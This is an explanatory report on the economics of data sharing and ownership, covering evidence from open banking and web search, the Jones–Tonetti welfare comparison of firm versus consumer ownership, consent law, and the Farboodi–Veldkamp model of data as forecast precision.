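Babina, Bahaj and colleagues (2021), in *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry*, counted 49 countries with open banking policies and found that adopting one spurred investment in financial startups. Investors evidently expect access to banks' data to help newcomers.

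Evidence from web search, however, suggests that Google would have little to fear from sharing its data. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, combined an experiment on 2,354 desktop users with internal records from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. They estimate that if Bing had all of Google's data on searches and clicks, the share of results that users click would rise only from 23.5% to 24.8%. Better results would not win Bing many users either. When the researchers reversed the order of Bing's results for some participants, Bing's market share fell by an estimated 3.4 percentage points, an effect too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate of how Google's data would affect Bing's results rests on strong assumptions, and Allcott and colleagues call that part of their work speculative.

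The International Center for Law & Economics, in *Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026), a comment on planned EU rules, cites testimony in the US case against Google that the remaining quality gap between the two search engines came from innovation and better algorithms, not user data. The comment is advocacy, but on this point it agrees with the experiment.

Bing would pay little for data that barely helps it, so Google may sell little even when the risk is so small that the formula seems to imply it should sell a great deal. At the baseline risk, a firm would share only about 4% of its data if η were 0.01 instead of 0.06. Low sales can therefore reflect weak demand as well as fear, and an observer can't tell which from the sales alone.

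News publishers face a more direct threat. Google's AI Overviews answer a search query at the top of the results page and link to sources. Singh and Morton (2025) argue in *A Roadmap for a Monopolization Case Against Google* that fewer people now click through to publishers' sites, and that this has contributed to falling advertising revenue. Their account stresses the harm because they are making a legal case, but it illustrates why the danger depends so much on the kind of data. Readers want the news article itself, so a company that can reuse it can take the publisher's readers, whereas a rival that obtains click records still has to use them to build a better search engine.

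None of these studies shows a yearly takeover risk near 20%. But a risk of about 1% is enough for firms to hoard data, and the bank results can't rule that out, since takeovers often begin with lost customers. Firms also choose which data to sell, and they probably sell the safest first, so the data they sell is a poor guide to the danger of selling the rest. The evidence fits a δ0 well below 0.4 for most data and higher for data that can substitute for the product.

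### Selling predictions instead of data

A firm that fears its rivals can keep its data and sell predictions made with it. Admati and Pfleiderer (1990), in *Direct and Indirect Sale of Information*, compared the two options for a monopolist with private information about a financial market. In a direct sale, traders see some version of the information and invest as they like. In an indirect sale, the monopolist uses the information to build a portfolio and sells shares in it. When traders are alike and prices are linear, a direct sale can capture more of what buyers are willing to pay, while an indirect sale gives the seller more control over how buyers use the information. The better choice depends on how much of the information is revealed by market prices.

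Bergemann and Bonatti (2018), in *Markets for Information*, point out that search engines sell information indirectly. A search engine could tell advertisers what each user is looking for, but it earns more by selling advertising slots next to particular searches. Similarly, an AI company can charge for a model's answers without releasing the model's training data.

Selling predictions delivers one of the two gains from reuse described in the earlier sections, because many firms can use the same trained program at once. The other gain, training a program on several firms' data, requires somebody to combine that data. The importance of combining data depends on how evenly it is spread among firms. The table applies the formula D^0.06 to a small hospital, with every hospital's data treated as equally useful to it. "Best predictions" means predictions bought from the hospital with the most data.

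| Who holds the data | Output with own data only | With the best predictions | With all data pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hospitals with 1 unit each | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.32 |
| One hospital with 50 units, 50 with 1 unit each | 1.00 | 1.26 | 1.32 |

If one hospital holds half the data, the others can get most of the benefit of pooling by buying its predictions, but buying from any single hospital gains them nothing when all are the same size. A hospital could buy predictions from all 100 programs and average them, which would remove much of the random error. The average would still miss a rare cancer that each hospital had seen only once, because no program would have had enough examples to learn from.

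Buyers of predictions can also use them only for the task the seller's program was built for. The hospital's photographs could help someone else detect eczema, but a program that classifies moles can't. Only the seller can combine the photographs with new data, such as genetic tests.

Buyers also have reason to distrust a seller who competes with them. Cabrales and Gottardi (2013), in *Markets for Information*, studied markets where firms sell reports to potential competitors who can't verify them. The quality of the reports then depends on the seller's conflict of interest. Repeated use reduces this problem, since a hospital, for example, can compare predictions with later biopsies.

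*Information Sale and Competition*, a study of selling forecasts to competing firms, finds that the seller's best strategy and profit depend strongly on how intensely the buyers compete. If a forecast is worth more to a firm whose rivals lack it, the seller may earn most by selling to only a few firms. That would limit the forecast's spread even though another copy costs little.

A firm that withholds its data may still be willing to sell predictions, because buying them can keep a rival dependent and make it less likely to displace the seller. Lei, Chen and Sen (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, worked with a Chinese technology company that used a leading search engine's suggested searches alongside its own. In a 108-day experiment with more than two million users, they removed the leader's suggestions for a randomly chosen group. Clicks on suggestions fell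 by 4.6% on average, with a loss of 8 to 9% in the first three weeks and about 4% by the end. The company's own suggestions seem to have improved as it collected more data, which suggests that buying the leader's predictions had been slowing that improvement.

### Why firms would rather merge

Firms that fear selling data to each other can pool it by merging. If two hospital networks merge, they can train a program on all their patients' images without letting a competitor see any. Jones and Tonetti describe the firm in their model as the boundary within which data can move.

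The gain from merging depends on how much data firms already trade. The next table gives the extra output per worker that merging firms in the 100-firm example would get from pooling their data, before any feedback from higher sales.

| Firms merging | If no firm sells data | If every firm sells 13% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 15% | 2.7% |
| All 100 | 32% | 13% |

A ban on data sales would make the gain from merging two firms more than ten times as large. A privacy law that stops firms from sharing data with each other, but lets each firm use data freely across its own divisions, therefore encourages mergers.

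Pooling data is a real benefit of a merger, but a competition authority should ask whether the firms could get the same benefit by licensing data to each other. The firms may object that licensing would help a rival compete. That gives their owners a good reason to prefer a merger, but customers would benefit from the competition.

The newsletter Open Banker proposes that merger reviewers measure how well companies' datasets complement each other, as well as their market shares. Reviewers would then catch mergers they would miss by looking only at market shares, such as one between a small firm with unusual data and a large firm in another market. But the measure isn't enough to decide a case, because datasets that complement each other well bring larger gains to customers and also leave rivals further behind. Jones and Tonetti warn that data can be a barrier to entry, though their model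 includes this only through the formula for δ.

The Jones–Tonetti model is a poor guide to whether an authority should let firms merge, because it includes the gain from pooling everyone's data in one economy-wide firm but leaves out much of the harm that firm would do. A monopoly's high prices normally put off buyers and leave workers underused, which reduces output. In the model, people supply a fixed amount of labour that firms can use only to make existing products or create new ones, so high prices don't waste any of it.

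## Who should own data: firms, consumers or nobody may sell

In the model so far, firms own the data their customers generate, and at the baseline they share much less of it than a planner would. Jones and Tonetti ask whether a different owner would do better. They compare four allocations, each of which determines how many people work at each firm and who may use which data.

- The planner chooses everything, including how much data firms share.
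- Firms own the data and sell some of it to one another through the data intermediary.
- Consumers own the data and sell two licences to it. One lets the firm that made a product use the data about that product. The other lets the intermediary bundle the data and sell it to every firm.
- Nobody may sell data, though firms may still use what they learn from their own customers.

Firm ownership most closely resembles today's market, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business, where Jones and Tonetti work. The ban on selling data is a simplified version of a strict privacy law.

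### What lost privacy costs

The comparison needs a price for privacy. In the model, a person's well-being in any year is the benefit of consumption minus two privacy costs. When all firms are alike, it is:

u = log c − (κ/2N) × x² − (κ̃/2) × x̃²

Here c is consumption per person. The weights κ and κ̃ measure how much people mind a firm using its own data (x) and other firms using that data (x̃), and both equal 0.2 at the baseline. Because the formula squares x̃, sharing a little data does almost no harm. Sharing 13% of the data is as bad as losing 0.2% of consumption. The equivalent loss is 3% for sharing 56% and 10% for sharing everything.

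These weights are guesses, and Jones and Tonetti meant them to be high. They cite a study by Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2017) in which most of the MIT students surveyed were willing to share three close friends' email addresses for a free pizza. They also note that people may feel differently about sharing data on everything they buy.

In the model, the privacy harm from a firm's use of its own data is divided by N, the number of firms. With about 100,000 firms, letting every firm use all of its own data harms people as much as losing a millionth of their consumption would. Jones and Tonetti say that firms overuse their own data, since a firm uses 100% of it and the planner would allow 56%, but this overuse has almost no effect on their welfare numbers. The results therefore offer little to readers who mainly worry about what a single large company knows about its own customers.

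The model also leaves out two ways that data can hurt the person it describes. A seller might charge more to someone whose records show that they will pay it, and an insurer might turn away someone whose records show poor health. If the model included these harms, the planner would probably share less than 56%.

### How much the planner and consumers share

Both choices come from comparing the gain from sharing 1% more data with the cost. Start with the planner. When there are many firms, nearly all the data a firm uses comes from others, so sharing 1% more gives every firm 1% more data. After the feedback loop, output rises by η/(1−η)%, or 0.064%. The privacy cost rises by 1% of κ̃x̃². The planner shares more until the two are equal, which gives the formula from the previous section:

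x̃ = √((1/κ̃) × η/(1−η)) = √(5 × 0.0638) = 0.56

Consumers face the same privacy cost but a smaller gain. In the model, firms' payments for data add up to a fraction η/(1−η) × (σ−1)/σ of everything people spend, or 4.8% at the baseline. Selling 1% more data therefore raises a person's income by 0.048%, less than the 0.064% by which it raises output. Consumers stop selling at:

x̃ = √((1/κ̃) × η/(1−η) × (σ−1)/σ) = √(0.319 × 0.75) = 0.49

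The extra factor reflects firms' power over their prices. A firm that uses more data can make more of its product, but it has to cut its price to sell the extra units. With σ = 4, producing 1% more raises revenue by only 0.75%. The firm therefore values data at three-quarters of what it is worth to society, and offers consumers a price based on that lower value.

In *Consumers should own their data*, Jones and Tonetti trace the mispricing of data to two familiar problems. Firms with market power are the wrong size, and people who start firms capture only part of the value of a new product, so too few firms are started. In the online appendix, they derive subsidies that would correct both problems. At the baseline, their formulas imply a subsidy of about 31% on firms' revenue and 7% on the cost of starting a firm. These subsidies are very large for a gain worth half a percent of consumption,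 as the next table shows.

The consumers' formula leaves out δ0, the parameter for how much selling data raises a firm's risk of being displaced by a rival. People who sell driving data from their Teslas to Waymo lose nothing if Waymo then displaces Tesla. Consumer ownership comes close to the planner's choice because consumers weigh the loss of privacy but not the loss of a firm.

Consumers gain because firms with more data make better products. The fees that consumers collect for their data do not add to this gain. Firms know that their customers can sell the data that comes with each purchase, so they raise their prices by the same 4.8%. Everyone in the model has the same tastes, but in practice a person who refused to sell any data would pay the higher price and receive no fees.

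### The welfare results

The table gives the results from the September 2019 version of the paper. Welfare is consumption-equivalent, so 0.925 means people are as well off as they would be in the planner's economy with 7.5% less consumption.

| | Own data used (x) | Shared fraction (x̃) | Consumption per person | Long-run growth a year | Yearly risk of takeover | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
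| Planner | 0.56 | 0.56 | 45.3 | 0.79% | 6.4% | 1 |
| Consumers own data | 0.49 | 0.49 | 44.7 | 0.79% | 4.8% | 0.995 |
| Firms own data | 1 | 0.13 | 40.7 | 0.79% | 0.3% | 0.925 |
| Ban on data sales | 1 | 0 | 22.4 | 0.67% | 0 | 0.396 |

Jones and Tonetti split each welfare loss into three parts. The next table shows each part as a multiplier, and the product of the three is welfare. A number above 1 is a gain relative to the planner's economy.

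| | Level of consumption | Privacy | Growth | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers own data | 0.987 | 1.008 | 1 | 0.995 |
| Firms own data | 0.898 | 1.031 | 1 | 0.925 |
| Ban on data sales | 0.495 | 1.032 | 0.775 | 0.396 |

When firms own data, they keep records to themselves because they fear their rivals, so people get more privacy than the planner would give them. The extra privacy is worth about 3% of consumption, but people also consume 10% less than under the planner. About 9 points of this shortfall come directly from firms having less data. The rest comes from the economy having fewer, larger firms, about 87,000 compared with the planner's 100,000.

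Firms already share little of their data when they own it, so the ban adds almost nothing to privacy, and it halves consumption. In the planner's economy, 100,000 firms each share 56% of their data, which gives a firm about 56,600 times as much data for each unit it sells as a firm under the ban. Even at η = 0.06, that doubles output (56,600^0.0638 = 2.01). People would prefer the ban to firm ownership only if κ̃ were more than 100, over 500 times the baseline. Tonetti told the American Economic Association in 2020 that a law against selling data protects privacy "in a really costly way".

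The consumption lost under a ban on selling data depends on how many firms can learn from one another. With 100 firms in an industry, consumption under the ban is 23% below the planner's by the same formula, compared with 50% in the full example.

The growth part is less certain because it depends heavily on the discount rate. The ban lowers growth by 0.13 percentage points a year, and the welfare loss is roughly that gap divided by ρ − g, the discount rate minus the population growth rate. At the baseline this is 2.5% − 2% = 0.5%, so people care almost as much about the distant future as about the present. If ρ were 4%, the same growth gap would lower welfare by 6% instead of 22%.

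### Why a second set of numbers exists

A slide deck that Jones and Tonetti presented in March 2020 gives welfare as 0.989 when consumers own data, 0.892 when firms do and 0.343 under the ban. The deck lists the same parameters as the 2019 paper, but its results do not follow from them. With the listed σ = 4, growth under the ban would be 0.67% a year, but the deck shows 0.50%, which requires σ = 5. With the listed η = 0.06, the planner would share 56% of data, but the deck shows 66%, which requires η = 0.08. The deck's results exactly match those in a draft they circulated in October 2018.

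| | October 2018 draft | September 2019 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of data, η | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Elasticity of substitution, σ | 5 | 4 |
| Discount rate, ρ | 3% | 2.5% |
| Shared fraction: planner | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Shared fraction: consumers own data | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Shared fraction: firms own data | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Welfare: consumers own data | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Welfare: firms own data | 0.892 | 0.925 |
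| Welfare: ban on data sales | 0.343 | 0.396 |

The deck apparently combines a new list of parameters with an old table of results, so the 2019 numbers are safer to quote. The change in η accounts for most of the difference in the loss from a ban. In 2018 Jones and Tonetti took η from studies of how fast image-recognition errors fall as the number of images grows. By 2019 they preferred to infer it from the share of GDP that data could plausibly account for, which they guessed was no more than 5%.

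The four allocations rank in the same order in the 2018 and 2019 versions. In both, firms sell about 27% as much data as consumers would. The American Economic Association's summary of the version published in the *American Economic Review* in September 2020 gives 25%.

### When firm ownership is better

Jones and Tonetti are least sure of δ0 and the privacy weights, so they recalculate welfare over a wide range of both, from 0.02 to 0.99. At η = 0.06, welfare under consumer ownership is 5.5% higher on average than under firm ownership, and 0.2% lower in the worst case. At η = 0.12, it is 8.2% higher on average and 0.7% lower in the worst case. They conclude that firm ownership gives higher welfare only when the threat of displacement is very weak and concern for privacy is very strong, and then only by a little.

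The formulas show why the window is so narrow. As long as nobody sells all their data, the comparison depends only on the ratio of δ0 to κ̃. The table keeps κ̃ at 0.2 and varies the risk of takeover.

| Yearly risk if a firm sold all its data | Fraction firms sell | Welfare gain from moving ownership to consumers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (baseline) | 13% | 7.5% |
| 5% | 26% | 2.8% |
| 2.5% | 36% | 1.0% |
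| 1% | 57% | −0.2% |
| 0.5% | 81% | 0.7% |
| 0.33% | 100% | 2.8% |

Firm ownership of data does better than consumer ownership when the risk from selling everything is between about 0.7% and 1.4% a year. In that range, firms happen to share about as much data as the planner would. The range, like the threshold for overselling, rises in proportion to people's concern for privacy. If κ̃ were 0.99, it would run from about 3.4% to 7.1%.

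The average lead of 5.5% is a poor guide to the likely gain because it gives equal weight to risks as high as 50% a year. The evidence on banks and search engines in the previous section suggests a risk well below 20% for most data. If the true figure is between 2.5% and 5%, moving ownership from firms to consumers is worth between 1% and 3% of consumption, before counting the cost of the change. That is still a lot of money, but administrative costs could easily cancel it out.

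### The premises behind consumer ownership

The case for giving consumers ownership can be broken into five premises.

1. Firms gain from data about other firms' customers.
2. Firms that own data sell too little of it.
3. Consumers choose sensibly between their own privacy and the price that buyers offer.
4. No firm can buy exclusive rights to a customer's data.
5. Selling costs consumers next to nothing in time and effort.

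Other firms' data is probably worth a lot in radiology and very little to casinos. Whether firms sell too little data depends on the risk of takeover.

The premise that consumers choose sensibly seems reasonable in some settings. Jones and Tonetti cite Miller and Tucker (2017), who found that genetic testing spreads more readily where patients control whether others may pass on their results. This suggests that some people who would otherwise avoid testing want control over their data rather than complete secrecy. But a person's data often reveals something about relatives, neighbours or people with similar habits, and the person selling it has no reason to take that into account.

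Most of the practical difficulty comes from the remaining two premises, which concern what contracts people can sign and what it costs to sign them.

### Why the first owner matters

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that if people can bargain freely and at no cost, who owns something at the start doesn't affect efficiency. Suppose a field is worth $500 a year to a farmer and $800 to a beekeeper. If the beekeeper owns it, she keeps it. If the farmer owns it, she buys it from him for something between $500 and $800. The beekeeper ends up with the field either way, and initial ownership affects only how much money each of them has. Economists call this result the Coase theorem.

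If the Coase theorem applied to data, the four allocations would reduce to two, because firms and consumers would agree to share the same fraction of the data whoever owned it first. Jones and Tonetti say they could have set up the model that way, but they assume the theorem fails because consumers cannot commit to sell their data to only one firm. A farmer who sells a field no longer has it, whereas a driver who sells her records to Tesla still has them and can sell them to Waymo.

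In the slides, Jones and Tonetti add that firms cannot commit either. A company that promises its customers not to use or sell their data still has the data and is tempted to break the promise. As evidence, they mention the many news stories about firms using data in ways their public statements had ruled out.

Liu, Ma and Veldkamp describe a commitment problem that makes exclusive sales of data hard to police. A seller can easily alter a dataset so that it differs from the original but works just as well. A buyer who paid for sole rights would then have trouble proving that a rival's file came from the same source.

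### If firms could buy exclusive rights

A promise of exclusivity can be worth paying for even if it is hard to police, so it matters how much a firm would offer for one. That amount can be calculated from the model's numbers.

When consumers own data and sell 49% of it, each firm faces a 4.8% yearly risk of takeover. Profits are about 20% of sales. With ρ at 2.5%, a firm would give up profit worth about 13% of its sales every year to be free of that risk. Its customers earn 4.8% of their spending by selling data about the product, but half of this only makes up for the loss of privacy, so they would accept anything above 2.4%. (The takeover risk and the data income are both 4.8% only because δ0/2 and κ̃ both happen to be 0.2.)

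Any discount between 2.4% and 13% would therefore be acceptable to both the firm and its customers. Once customers accepted, the firm would be the only seller of their data and would sell 13% of it, as under firm ownership. If every firm did this, welfare would fall from 0.995 to 0.925, and the only difference from firm ownership would be who received the discount.

Each exclusive data sale benefits the buyer and the seller, but everyone is worse off once all firms have signed such deals, because the people harmed by each deal have no part in negotiating it. When Tesla buys exclusive rights to a driver's data, other carmakers can't learn from her trips, which hurts them and their customers. For Coase's argument to work, they would all have to join the bargain and pay her to refuse. With 100,000 firms this is hopeless, and each firm would rather let the others pay.

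Jones and Tonetti rule out exclusive contracts by assuming either that the law bans them or that customers can't keep a promise of exclusivity. The ban on exclusivity matters as much as the grant of ownership, though it gets far less attention. It would not need to be perfectly enforced. If half of a firm's customers signed exclusive deals and the others went on selling 49% of their data, an average of 31% would be shared. Output would be about 3% below its level without such deals, compared with 8% below if everyone had signed.

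A firm may also get exclusivity without a contract. Tesla's customers do not have the camera recordings from their cars, so a right to sell the recordings is worth nothing unless Tesla has to hand them over in a form that Waymo can use. Jones and Tonetti mention the view of Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, that access to data may matter more than ownership. The newcomers that gained from open banking, for example, had access to banks' records without owning them.

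Jones and Tonetti also discuss a 2019 model by Dosis and Sand-Zantman, in which the better owner depends on how much the data is worth to the firm and how well consumers can make money from it. That model leaves out the nonrivalry of data. The Jones–Tonetti model also leaves open how well consumers can make money from data, because it assumes that selling is free.

### Consent as a licence

Privacy laws usually require people's consent but do not make them owners of their data. The licence in the model has a price, covers all buyers and involves negligible transaction costs, features that consent usually lacks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the 2026 paper that applies the model to India's data protection law, shows how easily consent can be treated as equivalent to the licence.

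A person who can refuse to share her data but isn't paid for agreeing has a strong reason to refuse, because she gains privacy while the loss of output from her missing data is spread across everybody. Jones and Tonetti therefore expect a law that lets people opt out of data sales, such as California's Consumer Privacy Act, to have much the same effect as a ban. In practice, many people never change a setting, so the outcome depends on the default. If silence counts as agreement, firms stay in control of the data, and if it counts as refusal, hardly any data is sold.

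The law limits how broadly a consumer can license her data. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 requires consent to be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous. Consent covers only the data needed for a stated purpose, and a person may withdraw it as easily as she gave it. Europe's data protection regulation has similar rules. In the Jones–Tonetti model, a consumer sells one licence that lets the intermediary pass her data to any firm for any use, which is close to the opposite of specific consent. Buyers would also pay less for a licence that could end on any day. The model avoids that problem because its data lasts for only one period, so a person who changes her mind stops selling. In practice, a developer who has already trained a program on her data can't easily remove it.

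The cost of licensing personal data depends on how many firms each licence covers. Suppose a person spends $1,000 a year in an industry of 100 firms. On the model's numbers, she would earn $48 from her data, but half of that makes up for lost privacy, leaving a net gain of $24. If she must consider each firm separately, she gains 24 cents per decision. If each decision takes one minute and her time is worth $15 an hour, it costs her 25 cents, which is more than she gains. One licence covering all 100 firms would cost her the same 25 cents and gain her $24.

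So consent is an easy way to license data only if somebody can gather many permissions into one. The Indian act provides for consent managers, registered intermediaries through which a person can give, review and withdraw consents in one place. They resemble the model's data intermediary, but they manage permissions instead of buying data. They could cut the time for each consent from a minute to a few seconds, but each consent would still have to name its purpose.

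Consumer ownership can raise output above its level under firm ownership even if not everyone sells data. Suppose some people sell 49% of their data and the rest sell none. If 26% of people sell, firms get as much data as they would under firm ownership at the baseline, so output rises only if more than roughly one person in four sells. That threshold is higher if firms would share more than 13% on their own. If only 10% of people sell, output is about 14% below what it would be if everyone sold and about 6% below its level under firm ownership.

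These figures are based on the assumption that people who sell their data are like those who don't, which may not be true for some uses. A program that learns to recognise skin cancer only from patients who sold their data could do badly on everyone else, and adding more patients of the same kind would not fix it.

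## Data as the accuracy of forecasts: the Farboodi and Veldkamp model

In Jones and Tonetti's formula, D^η, more data raises output, but the formula doesn't explain why. In Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, data raises output by improving a firm's predictions. The firm has to make choices before it knows how they will turn out, and better predictions lead to fewer costly mistakes. The value of data is therefore the value of a more accurate forecast. Data lasts a single period in Jones and Tonetti's model, whereas in Farboodi and Veldkamp's, last year's data still helps this year, though less if conditions have changed.

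### Guessing at a moving target

Suppose a bakery chain must decide each year what share of its loaves to make with rye. Some share would be best, but nobody knows it exactly, and it drifts as tastes change. Farboodi and Veldkamp call the best choice the optimal technique, which could equally be a delivery route or a staffing level. It has two parts, θ and a one-off shock. No data can predict the shock, which differs between firms and from one period to the next. Data can reveal θ, which moves like this:

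next θ = θ̄ + ρ(θ − θ̄) + a random change with variance σθ²

Here θ̄ is the long-run average of θ, and ρ measures persistence. When ρ is close to 1, a change in tastes lasts for many years. Farboodi and Veldkamp use ρ = 0.98 and σθ² = 0.0026 when they fit the model to the US economy. If the bakery measures shares from 0 to 1, these values mean that the best share typically changes by about 5 percentage points a year, since √0.0026 ≈ 0.05.

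A firm with k units of capital makes k^α units of its product. In the simplest version of the model, the quality A of each unit is:

A = Ā − (firm's technique − best technique)²

Ā is the quality that a perfect guess would give. Because the error is squared, missing by 20 percentage points lowers quality four times as much as missing by 10. The firm's best choice is its average estimate of θ, so expected quality depends only on how far that estimate is likely to be from the truth.

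Production also generates data. Making k^α units yields z × k^α data points, each equal to next period's θ plus noise. A bakery with loyalty cards has a higher z than one that only takes cash.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the US, where the calibration gives one |
|---|---|---|
| θ | The part of the best technique that data can reveal | |
| ρ | Persistence of θ | 0.98 |
| σθ² | Variance of the yearly change in θ | 0.0026 |
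| α | Exponent on capital | 0.4 |
| z | Data points per unit produced | |
| σε² | Variance of the noise in one data point | |
| Ω | Stock of knowledge | |
| ι | Partial nonrivalry | 1 |

(Both α and ρ had other meanings in Jones and Tonetti's model.)

The model includes the one-off shock so that a firm cannot work out θ exactly from the quality of its own product at the end of each period. If it could, all its older data would become worthless.

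Farboodi and Veldkamp also assume that every firm is trying to forecast the same θ. If each firm had its own unrelated target, no firm would want to buy another's data. The assumption is as strong as Jones and Tonetti's assumption that all data is equally useful to all firms, and it fails in the same cases, such as a casino's loyalty records. An extension of the model relaxes it slightly by giving products several attributes, each with its own target. A firm then learns nothing about one attribute from data about another, and it learns most about the attributes it already sells.

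### The stock of knowledge

The stock of knowledge, Ω, is the precision of a firm's forecast of θ, defined as one divided by the expected squared error. If the bakery's estimate of the best rye share is typically off by 10 percentage points, its expected squared error is 0.1², or 0.01, and Ω is 100. Expected quality is then Ā − 1/Ω, minus a fixed amount for the unpredictable shock.

Precision is a convenient measure because it adds up. When errors follow a normal distribution, Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on new evidence, implies that the precision of the new forecast equals the precision of the old one plus the precision of each new data point, which is 1/σε². If σε² is 10, a single data point is almost all noise and adds only 0.1, but a hundred of them add 10. Those hundred points reduce a bakery's typical error from 22 percentage points to 18 if it starts at Ω =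 20, but only from 10 points to 9.5 if it starts at Ω = 100.

The value of all the data the firm has recorded therefore depends only on one number, Ω, although the firm still needs the content of the data to choose a rye share. The firm can also calculate in advance how accurate next year's forecast will be, but not the forecast itself.

A firm learns nothing about θ from other firms' results, because it can infer from average quality in the market how accurately rivals have forecast θ, but not whether they think it is high or low.

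### Why abundant data ages faster

Suppose the bakery gets no new data for a year. Its estimate of this year's θ has an expected squared error of 1/Ω. Next year's θ is ρ times this year's deviation from the average, plus a random change. The old error therefore shrinks by a factor of ρ², and the variance of the random change comes on top:

next year's squared error = ρ²/Ω + σθ²

Turning this back into a precision gives the stock of knowledge that survives the year:

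Ω after a year = Ω / (ρ² + σθ²Ω)

The loss rate, or depreciation rate, is the fraction that doesn't survive:

loss rate = 1 − 1/(ρ² + σθ²Ω)

| Ω today | Typical error today | Typical error after a year without new data | Ω after a year | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22.4 points | 22.5 points | 19.8 | 1% |
| 100 | 10.0 points | 11.0 points | 81.9 | 18% |
| 500 | 4.5 points | 6.7 points | 221 | 56% |

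All three bakeries face the same drift in tastes, about 5 points a year. A bakery whose forecast was already off by 22 points loses little of its knowledge to this drift. For a bakery that was off by only 4.5 points, the drift is larger than the original error, so more than half of its knowledge is gone within a year. However much a firm knows today, it can carry at most 1/σθ², or about 385, into next year. The same is true of other forecasts. A ship's exact position yesterday is much less useful today, while a rough idea of which ocean it is in is about as useful as before.

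The loss rate also depends on what the firm is forecasting. If σθ² were ten times as large, the bakery with Ω = 20 would lose about 32% a year instead of 1%. Farboodi and Veldkamp contrast data on where customers live, which stays useful for a long time, with data on stock market order flow, which doesn't.

With these parameters, the formula gives a negative loss when Ω is below about 15, the precision a firm would have if it knew only the long-run average of θ and how much θ tends to vary. A firm that knows less than that becomes more certain just by waiting, since θ drifts back towards its average. Farboodi and Veldkamp say this case never arises in their model.

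Adding new data gives the full rule for the stock of knowledge, which they call Lemma 1:

next Ω = Ω / (ρ² + σθ²Ω) + (data generated + data bought − ι × data sold) / σε²

In Farboodi and Veldkamp's July 2024 draft, the rule is correct in Lemma 1, but equation 8 has ρ⁻² in place of ρ². Even with ρ so close to 1, the error would raise the loss rate at Ω = 20 from 1% to 8.5%. Lemma 1 and equation 8 agree in the version that the *Review of Economic Studies* accepted in June 2026.

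Accountants normally write off an asset at a constant rate. The accepted version gives two constant rates for data, about 30% a year in one place (a three-year life) and 6.6% in another (a fifteen-year life). With the model's numbers, either rate could be right for some firm, but no single rate is right for a firm whose stock of data is growing.

### What a seller loses

In Lemma 1, ι represents partial nonrivalry. It is the fraction of sold data whose value the seller loses. Suppose the bakery generates 100 data points and sells 40 of them, and ι is 0.25. The buyer gains 40 data points, while the seller keeps 90. If data were rival, like flour, ι would be 1 and the seller would keep 60. If data were fully nonrival, ι would be 0 and the seller would keep all 100. The loss applies to every sale, so the seller loses as much by selling one data point to four buyers as by selling four data points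 to one buyer.

Farboodi and Veldkamp interpret ι as lost market power, privacy rules or transaction costs, all of which depend on the particular sale and market rather than on the data itself. Lost market power depends on the buyer, since a bakery that sells its records to a bakery on another continent loses no customers. A legislature could change the privacy rules without altering any records. Transaction costs depend on lawyers, file formats and marketplaces. Their slides add that many data contracts forbid the seller to keep using the data it sold, but the parties chose that term. Benchmark questions that lose their value once a model has trained on them come closer to a loss in the data itself, but they aren't among the three interpretations. The model simplifies by giving ι the same value for all sales.

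Counting the loss in data points is also a simplification. In the equations, a firm that sells data ends up with worse forecasts. This is realistic if a contract or privacy rule makes the seller delete its copy. But if the seller loses customers to a better-informed rival, only its profits fall, and its forecasts are as good as before.

*Data sales and data dilution* (Liu, Ma and Veldkamp, 2025) describes a related loss in the market. A buyer pays less for data if the seller may later sell the same data to the buyer's rivals.

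Partial nonrivalry gives even identical firms a reason to trade data, whereas trade in most goods requires the buyer to value the good more than the seller does. Say that a data point is worth $1 to any firm and that ι, the fraction of sold data that the seller loses, is 0.25. The seller gives up 25 cents' worth of knowledge and the buyer gains a dollar's worth, so both are better off at any price in between. The slides show that an outcome with no trade is not an equilibrium even when all firms are alike. Some firms become sellers and others buyers, and the sellers end up knowing less. Trade stops growing only when an extra data point would be worth four times as much to a seller as to a buyer, or 1/ι times in general.

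When firms differ in z, and ι is low enough, the firms that are best at collecting data end up with smaller stocks of knowledge than the others, because they specialise in selling it. This matters when judging a company's importance in the data market by how much data it collects.

### What a data point is worth

A firm can sell a data point, but most data never reaches a market, so there is usually no price to look up. Farboodi and Veldkamp instead work out what a whole firm is worth with a given stock of knowledge. A firm's value today is this period's profit plus the discounted value of the firm next period:

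V(Ω) = the largest possible value of [P × A × k^α − Ψ − m × b − r × k + V(next Ω)/(1 + r)]

The firm chooses its capital k and the number of data points it buys, b, which is negative if it sells data. Its revenue is P × A × k^α, where P is the price per unit of quality. Each data point costs m, and the firm rents capital at the interest rate r. Ψ is the cost of adapting to new data. For example, a firm that has never analysed data needs new computer systems and staff with different skills before it can use much of it. Without this cost, every firm would buy all the data it wanted at once.

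More capital increases both a firm's current sales and the number of data points it has next period, so the firm produces more than it would if it cared only about current profit.

The marginal value of data, V′(Ω), is the rise in the firm's value from one more unit of Ω. It is also the most the firm would pay for a data point of that precision. An appendix to the 2024 draft splits this value into the extra revenue this period from better quality, P × k^α/Ω², and the value of whatever part of the extra knowledge survives into the next period.

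The table shows this calculation for a firm where P × k^α is $1 million, the interest rate is 5%, and new data replaces the knowledge the firm loses, so its stock of knowledge stays constant.

| Ω | Extra revenue this year from one more unit of Ω | Fraction of that unit that survives a year | Total value of the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $2,500 | 94% | about $23,200 |
| 100 | $100 | 64% | about $259 |
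| 500 | $4 | 19% | about $4.90 |

An extra unit of knowledge is worth less to a firm that already has a lot, because it improves the firm's forecasts less and wears off sooner. At Ω = 20, the extra unit's total value is more than nine times the revenue it adds this year, but at Ω = 500 it is only 1.2 times. The last unit also ages faster than the average one, so a firm with Ω = 100 loses 18% of its whole stock in a year but 36% of the last unit.

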